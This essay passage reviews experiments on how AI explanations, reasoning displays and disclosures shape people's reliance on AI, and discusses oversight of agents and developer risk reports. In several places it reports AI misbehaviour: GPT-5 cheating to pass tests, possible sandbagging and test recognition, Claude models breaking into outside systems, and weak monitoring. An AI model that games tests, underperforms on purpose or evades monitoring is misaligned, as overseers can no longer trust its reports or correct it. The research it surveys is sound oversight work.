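Other experiments give better evidence that one-sided text makes people accept more wrong answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers used an AI's suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict and 75% of the time if they saw written reasoning. For online workers, the figures were 76% and 80%. Highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect. Palod and colleagues also cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

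*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a study of AI judges, suggests one reason why reasoning can persuade when it shouldn't. In one example, a model asked about a Green Day song linked it to the wrong album, then reasoned consistently from there. Weaker AI judges tended to approve more answers after seeing a model's reasoning. People may respond differently, but they also can't detect a false starting point by checking only that each step follows from the one before.

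### How a dual explanation works

To produce a dual explanation, Palod and colleagues gave a language model the question and R1's answer, without saying whether the answer was right. They asked the model for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. They compare this to asking a reviewer for the strengths and weaknesses of a scientific paper.

One question asked for the value of

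$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer used symmetry. The numerator is the same at *x* and −*x*, and the factors 1/(1 + *eˣ*) and 1/(1 + *e⁻ˣ*) add up to 1. The integral therefore equals that of *x*² cos *x* from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2.

The case against R1's answer included two possible errors. Misjudging the numerator would make the symmetry argument fail, and a sign error in a later step would give π²/4 + 2, another of the four options. The solution contains neither error, so a reader who notices that the objections are all hypothetical has a reason to accept the answer. If R1 had chosen π²/4 + 2, the same objection about the sign could have described its actual mistake.

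A dual explanation thus helps if the case against an answer is more convincing when the answer is wrong, and if readers can tell the difference. Neither condition is certain to hold. The model has to object to every answer, even a good one, and it may miss the real flaw in a bad one. Readers also need to know enough to weigh the arguments.

The results fit this last point, though the groups are small. Among people who thought they might be able to solve a problem given time, 64% of judgements were right with the dual explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Among people who couldn't solve it, 57% were right with the dual explanation, 47% with the answer alone and 59% with the full trace. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with the dual explanation (62%) than with no explanation (80%), perhaps because it made them doubt what they knew.

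An earlier fact-checking experiment is less encouraging. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who read retrieved source passages with people who read contrastive explanations, a forerunner of dual explanations. Those who read the explanations were less confident in their judgements, whether they were right or wrong. This looks more like general caution than an ability to tell when they were wrong.

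### When people can check the steps

The exam questions were too hard for most participants to check R1's work. Two other experiments from 2026 used easier problems, and their results appear to conflict.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well 50 people could find errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The problems involved school arithmetic, logic and facts from a supplied text. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants which step, if any, was wrong.

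| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan first, then steps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People were best at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, but slightly more of them preferred the format that began with a plan. The largest group said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, where false alarms were most common. Each false-alarm rate is based on only about 25 answers, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 95.5% and 57.1%.

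Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make reasoning easier to check by dividing it into self-contained steps and letting readers click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. Eighty people each judged four solutions to school maths problems, two of which were wrong. People given the redesigned traces rated them more useful and easier to use than people given ordinary traces rated theirs, but they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

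The results for catching mistakes look worse. Only 13 of the 37 people with redesigned traces recognised either of the two wrong solutions they saw, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. By a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The redesigned traces were about three times as long, so readers had to read more before reaching the mistake.

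Whether people could check the steps explains part of the pattern across these experiments. People judging exam answers they couldn't check were right only 54–60% of the time. But Lim and colleagues used problems from the same collection of school maths questions as Schröppel, and only Lim and colleagues' participants were good at finding mistakes.

Their task made errors easier to find in two ways. The question told them to look for a faulty step, and they could compare versions of the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Schröppel's participants saw one solution and had to decide whether it was right. The mistakes were also the model's own, made on problems that were too hard for it even though it solves about 95% of the collection. Showing reasoning therefore seems to help most when people can check the steps and have a reason to do so.

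People can sometimes check an answer against outside evidence instead of following the reasoning. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*, with an experiment that is also part of Sun's thesis. They gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents they could click to open. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

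| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Gap | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |

The explanations made no significant difference, but the gap was much larger than in the exam experiment, plausibly because participants had access to evidence. They all had that access, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Another possible reason is that the alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", which may be easier to choose than declaring an answer wrong.

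Explanations made people less likely to check the evidence. Of those given an explanation, 55–57% opened all of it, compared with 83% of those without one. This did little harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence. It could do more harm if an explanation misrepresented its sources and the reader didn't check them.

### Do length, difficulty or waiting persuade by themselves?

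People might also accept an answer because a lot of work seems to have gone into it, regardless of its reasoning. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people answers from three older models, with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34.

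Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this ability as the chance that people rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The long explanations also gave more reasons, so the number of words may not have caused the increase in confidence.

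The difficulty of a model's reasoning seems less likely to persuade people. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text and asked 100 people to rate the same kinds. Training on R1's traces worked best for three of the four models, but people found those traces the hardest to understand. People rated on a five-point scale whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's traces scored 3.46, summaries of them scored 4.54, and traces that a simple algorithm generated to be correct scored 4.84. The algorithm's traces were among the least useful for training.

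In the exam experiment, people accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people deferred to reasoning because they couldn't follow it, since confusing traces would then have been the most persuasive. Their judgements were also more often right when they found the trace unhelpful (67% against 56%). However, they rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

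In the forecasting experiments in Cologne, by contrast, people followed a neural network at least as closely as a simpler method. Those participants read a description of a method and then saw a number. A reasoning trace takes more effort because the reader has to work through it for each answer, and a reader who gets confused may think the reasoning is wrong.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People with the 2-second wait rated its output as less thoughtful and less useful, and many people took longer delays as a sign of deliberation. But the delay didn't affect their logged behaviour, such as how often they sent new prompts.

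Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a much larger effect when answers appeared gradually. They used a French government website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. When someone entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or displayed a stored one all at once. Identical texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions incorrect more often.

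Slower answers gained little or nothing more. In 324,029 conversations, doubling the time an answer took to appear raised its chance of winning by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Watching the text appear matters more than how long it takes, perhaps because an instant answer looks canned or because a full block of text encourages skimming.

A display can also suggest reasoning while containing hardly any. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) showed some users of an advice chatbot a short "thinking" message for five seconds before each reply. One version said the guidance would be based on psychological studies, and people who saw it considered the chatbot competent and trustworthy. The researchers generated the advice the same way for everyone.

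None of these three studies measured how often people followed right and wrong advice. No published experiment seems to have measured this while varying the length of a reasoning trace, or the displayed thinking time, and keeping the answer the same. Such an experiment could show people the same answers, half of them wrong, with either a short or a long trace, and separately set the displayed thinking time to five seconds or two minutes. Detecting a 10-percentage-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers would take about 400 judgements of wrong answers per version, or 100 people judging four each, and somewhat more if each person's judgements are correlated.

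### Which displays improve discernment?

The case for using after-the-fact explanations that argue only for the answer is the weakest. They mostly make people accept more of the model's answers, and the model writes them for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Full traces and dual explanations look more promising, but the evidence for both comes mainly from one small experiment. Redesigning traces to be easier to use hasn't improved people's judgements so far.

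Linking a language model's claims to their sources doesn't necessarily change people's decisions. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a tool that matched a model's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary display, but didn't rely on it significantly less. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, however, both sources and visible contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. Contradictions are a useful clue when they appear mainly in wrong answers, but only three of that experiment's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained any.

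The clearest improvement came when a model's wording matched its confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The researchers selected the cases where an explanation's wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In those cases, people were significantly better at telling which answers were right.

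This wording passes the test of discernment because it varies with the chance that the answer is right. But it didn't help people give more correct answers themselves. Most knew too little about the questions to find a better answer when the model's answer was uncertain, so a warning would have been more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

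## Which disclosures would help people oversee advanced AI?

Someone who oversees an advanced AI system often has no answer to look up and no expert to ask. In most of the experiments so far, lay people did short tasks worth a few cents, and the researchers knew the right answers. Current systems match or beat skilled people at many tasks, and checking a single piece of their work, such as a large change to a program, could take a person a day or more.

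Findings about written arguments for an answer probably carry over to advanced AI better than findings about price models. Participants could improve on the flat-price model because they knew something about bathrooms that it had got wrong, and overseers of a stronger system will have fewer chances like that. They will be more like the high-school graduates who judged exam answers they couldn't work out themselves. Professionals with more at stake may try harder, but explanations seem to have sometimes misled the job-centre counsellors, who were making real decisions.

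### Judges who know less than the model

*Scalable oversight* is research on how people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise more capable ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on people who lacked the relevant expertise.

In the first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer with a probability, discussed the question with a language model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's guess (its answer when asked directly) was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, similar to the dual explanations in the exam experiment.

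| | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's guess (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final answers right | 69% | 73% |
| Error of stated probabilities (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Someone who started out 50% sure of the model's guess would end up 83% sure after a shift of 1.60 in log-odds, or 74% sure after a shift of 1.07.

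The arguments made people defer less, but it's unclear whether they helped people tell when the model was wrong. People who read them were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong (p < 0.001), and there was no sign that they were less accurate when it was right. This analysis was exploratory, though, and the gain in overall accuracy wasn't significant. The planned test of whether the arguments widened the gap between following right guesses and following wrong ones found no significant effect (p = 0.48).

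Perhaps the arguments made everyone move less towards the model's guesses, whether right or wrong. Even without the arguments, people moved about half as far towards wrong guesses as towards right ones, so a general reduction could change their final answers mainly where the guess was wrong. It would also explain why their stated probabilities got worse, since they hedged on the many questions where the model was right.

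Someone who copied the model's guesses would have scored 75%, more than either group. Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's guess was wrong. In 20 of them, the model's replies included arguments for the right answer. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. A model that makes consistent mistakes, or deceives competently, would contradict itself less.

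The second study gave people more time and access to outside evidence. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the UK $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of points that GPT-4 suggested looking into. Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought at least one of its suggestions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

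The lists didn't help. People who had them got 73% right, people who didn't got 74%, and GPT-4's own answers were 75% right. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Often fewer than half of the suggestions on a list were useful, and nothing showed people which ones. The clue was on the screen but didn't stand out, as with the bathroom price that some people could see in the flat experiment.

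In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions prompted longer conversations. But it also fits a simple strategy in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and copy the model when they don't. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

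In a study by Khan and colleagues, a model argued for an answer that was right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and so became less accurate.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An overseer can also decline to judge, and instead ask for more information or pass the case on. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people decline to answer much less often when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong.

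| | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, first experiment | 36% | 6% |
| Declined to answer, replication | 44% | 3% |
| Declined to answer, advice shown without asking | 35% | 1% |
| Right answers, second study | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, second study | 30 | 76 |

(The figures are for participants with no money at stake.)

Financial stakes helped a little. In the third study, some people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before each question. Among people who could ask the AI, this raised the share of declined answers from 2% to 8%. They also asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. But people without AI still declined far more often, 41% of the time with the same stakes.

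Relying on the chatbot could have been sensible delegation, because the participants didn't know its advice was wrong, and someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a good reason to ask it before answering. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out. The study didn't tell any group that the model was bad at visual details, which is the obvious disclosure to try. Without it, we can't tell how much of the drop came from a mistaken belief about the model and how much from having a fluent answer on the screen.

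### What a missed error costs

Team accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. For an overseer the two can differ enormously. Suppose an engineer has to approve each action that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, wants to take on a company's servers. Rejecting a good action wastes a few minutes, while accepting a bad one might delete the customer database. If *L* is the cost of accepting a wrong action and *c* the cost of rejecting a right one, then

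$$\text{expected loss per action} = (1-a)(1-y)L + a(1-x)c$$

As before, *a* is the share of proposed actions that are right, *x* is the share of right actions the engineer accepts, and *y* is the share of wrong actions the engineer rejects.

If an agent is right 99% of the time and *L* is 1,000 times *c*, a fall of 0.1 in *y* raises the average loss per action by *c*. *x* would have to fall by about 1, from accepting every good action to accepting none, to raise the loss by as much. A disclosure that makes the engineer miss ten more of every hundred bad actions therefore increases the total loss, however many good actions it saves from rejection.

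| | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected | Correct decisions | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 95% | 50% | 95% | 5.05*c* |
| A disclosure that raises deference | 99% | 40% | 98% | 6.01*c* |
| A disclosure that lowers deference | 80% | 60% | 80% | 4.20*c* |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0.99*c* |

A company that measured correct decisions would choose the second row, which has the highest loss in the table.

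In the last row, the cheapest policy is not to let the agent act at all. Reviewing its actions is worthwhile only if the engineer catches more than about 90% of the bad ones. In the exam experiment, people caught about half of the wrong answers whichever display they saw. If overseers do no better than that, no disclosure to them will make such an agent safe enough to use, and the company needs other protections, such as backups that reduce *L*.

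If the agent were more reliable, with 99.99% accuracy and the same costs, a ten-point fall in *y* would do only as much harm as a one-point fall in *x*. But this comparison depends on the agent's accuracy on the kind of action under review, which may be unknown for rare kinds.

Rare errors are also hard to study. Researchers need about 100 wrong actions to estimate *y* to within ten percentage points. At a 1% error rate, they would have to watch people review about 10,000 real actions to get that many. They can plant errors instead, but approvers who often see errors may become unusually watchful.

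### What to tell users

Most users can't test what a developer tells them, so they can only take it as a sign of quality or ignore it. The most useful statements are therefore the ones users can match to the question they are working on.

Accuracy figures can help people choose between systems, but a general chatbot has no single accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that because language models can attempt almost anything, they may seem competent at everything, and a high score on a famous exam would probably strengthen that impression. A short list of known weaknesses seems better. The same paper mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A lawyer who reads "This model sometimes invents court cases" knows what to check and can do it in minutes, whereas "This model can make mistakes" applies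 equally to every answer. But such lists go out of date with each new version, and people wouldn't read a long one.

For most users, the size of a model's training data is only a sign of prestige. The date the data ends is more useful because, like a list of inputs, it shows what the model may be missing. A user asking about last week's election can see that the model may have no information about it. Users would also benefit from knowing that a model tends to agree with them because of its training, since they could then avoid revealing which answer they hope for. But if they don't act on this disclosure, it only gives them a vague reason to distrust the model.

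Showing users a model's reasoning makes the most sense when they can check the steps. Even when they can't, hiding the reasoning completely would remove the occasional clue that the model took its answer from a hint in the question.

### What to tell people who approve an AI's actions

An engineer who approves an agent's work has more time and knowledge than most users, and usually more to lose. Knowing where the agent makes errors helps the engineer more than knowing its overall error rate. If the agent is nearly always right when it renames files but often wrong when it changes access permissions, the engineer can focus on checking the permission changes. An overall accuracy figure of 99% would also be true, but it might encourage the engineer to approve everything, which is the more harmful mistake when *L* is large.

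Information about how an AI was trained helps people oversee it if it tells them what to check. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. If an engineer knows that training rewarded an agent for passing automated tests, and that the agent has sometimes cheated to pass them, the engineer can check whether a change fixes the fault or only passes the test. Knowing only that the agent was "trained with reinforcement learning" wouldn't help the engineer decide what to check. The engineer may forget even a useful disclosure by the fortieth approval of the day, so it should appear beside the changes it applies to, like the message about unusual flats.

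For an agent, "internals" can include a log of what it did, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the tests it skipped. The log is better evidence than the agent's account of its reasons, and comparing the two can reveal a false account. But a log may run to thousands of lines, and reading all of it could take as much work as doing the task. In the second oversight study, 20 minutes per question and a list of things to check were not enough for the freelancers.

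Arguments for and against an action seem more useful to people overseeing advanced AI than to ordinary users. In the first oversight study, they didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, but they did raise it when the model was wrong. Accuracy in those cases is nearly all that matters when accepting a wrong action does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The finding still needs a planned test with professionals, who may get used to reading objections to every action and stop taking them seriously.

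Approvers also need an easy way to say they don't know. If they can only accept or reject, and their managers measure how many actions they clear per hour, they'll probably accept most of what they can't judge.

### What the law requires and what developers publish

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers much of what these professionals should learn. Article 13 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must give the organisations that use these systems instructions covering each system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover the training data, performance for particular groups of people and how to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, override it, stop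 it and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

The experiments suggest that Article 13 requires the more useful information. An overseer can check the case at hand against a list of circumstances that reduce accuracy. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, since urging people to be sceptical didn't help in the image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau. Neither article explicitly requires a provider to show that people catch more errors after reading the instructions.

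Under the original timetable, both articles were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the dates now in force may be different.

American state laws on the most advanced models concern catastrophic risk more than everyday accuracy. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they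 removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets similar duties, due to start in January 2027.

Federal law could override some of this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic that would have displaced a good deal of state law. He also reprints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

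Developers publish a system card with most major models, typically covering capability tests, safety tests and some of the training. Some also publish a separate argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models act on aims their developers didn't intend, is based on eight numbered claims. It then lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

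This format suits an evaluator, who can judge each claim separately, but it is little use to an engineer who has to decide within a minute whether to approve an action.

### What outside evaluators can do with a disclosure

If a developer states that a model can't carry out a long software task by itself, an evaluator can test this by giving the model such a task, which a user can't realistically do. But test results can also mislead, because a model might underperform on purpose or have been trained on similar tests.

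Disclosures about training and internals help rule these possibilities out. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. The AI review of the model's reasoning also suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. A model's reasoning is good evidence of its intentions only if training hasn't taught it to make that reasoning look harmless, so evaluators need to know about the training to interpret the reasoning.

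Developers have reasons not to publish all of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's response is to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's and let that team publish its conclusions.

Experts can review a risk report with even less access than that, as METR did in October 2026 with the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which included material missing from the public one. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

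Like the company, their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some of the withheld examples also persuaded them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

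If the risk is low because safeguards are strong, it might stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, it will rise as they improve. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion as Jurkovic and colleagues and still been wrong about how the risk would change.

We can't check whether accepting a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it is good judgment here, though it appears to be. In the experiments, researchers knew which advice was wrong, but nobody knows the true risk from these models. A year without a catastrophe would be almost as likely if the risk were moderate as if it were low.

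METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) similarly drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public version left out. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

METR was more critical when it had more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review covered a different part of the report, so the comparison doesn't show that access alone explains the difference.

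Preparing a disclosure can also expose problems before an evaluator reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The search found three cases. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth in a set that the search had missed.

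The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so an evaluator who receives that much material also has to rely on an AI's advice, and needs to know how often the AI misses an incident.

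### Would it be better to tell people less?

A company could take some of these experiments as a reason not to tell planners that its forecasts are averages, since planners who knew this might ignore good forecasts.

One objection to withholding details about a system is that it is paternalistic, because the company decides for other people what they can handle. It also removes accountability. A jobseeker whom a model rates as high-risk can't contest the rating without knowing what it was based on, and a planner can't report a flaw in a method that nobody has described. Because the company gains when people follow its product, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding details to avoid confusing users or to avoid criticism.

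Delegating the judgement to experts doesn't fully solve this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The science of how AI systems might escape human control is young, and companies rarely make claims in a form that anyone could verify. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on the tests. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. Like a planner given a forecast from "an algorithm", readers got advice from a source whose workings they couldn't inspect.

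The reply is that a developer can publish the full account for anyone who wants it, then test which part an approver should see at the moment of decision, and in what words. The experiments support this approach more than they support secrecy. Learning that demand was stable seems to have helped people in Cologne, as did learning that a flat was unusual in the experiments on flats. In neither case did information have to be withheld.

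A company that chooses how to present a disclosure can still influence what readers notice. Hardly anyone will see a warning on page 150 of a long report, even if the report is public. Testing a disclosure on readers protects them only if the test counts how many of the system's errors they catch, and if people outside the company can see the results. A test that counted how often readers accepted the system's answers would favour the most persuasive wording.

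Testing also doesn't address content that a developer withholds for security or commercial reasons, but readers can at least learn what is missing. For example, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which lets readers see where they are relying on METR's word.
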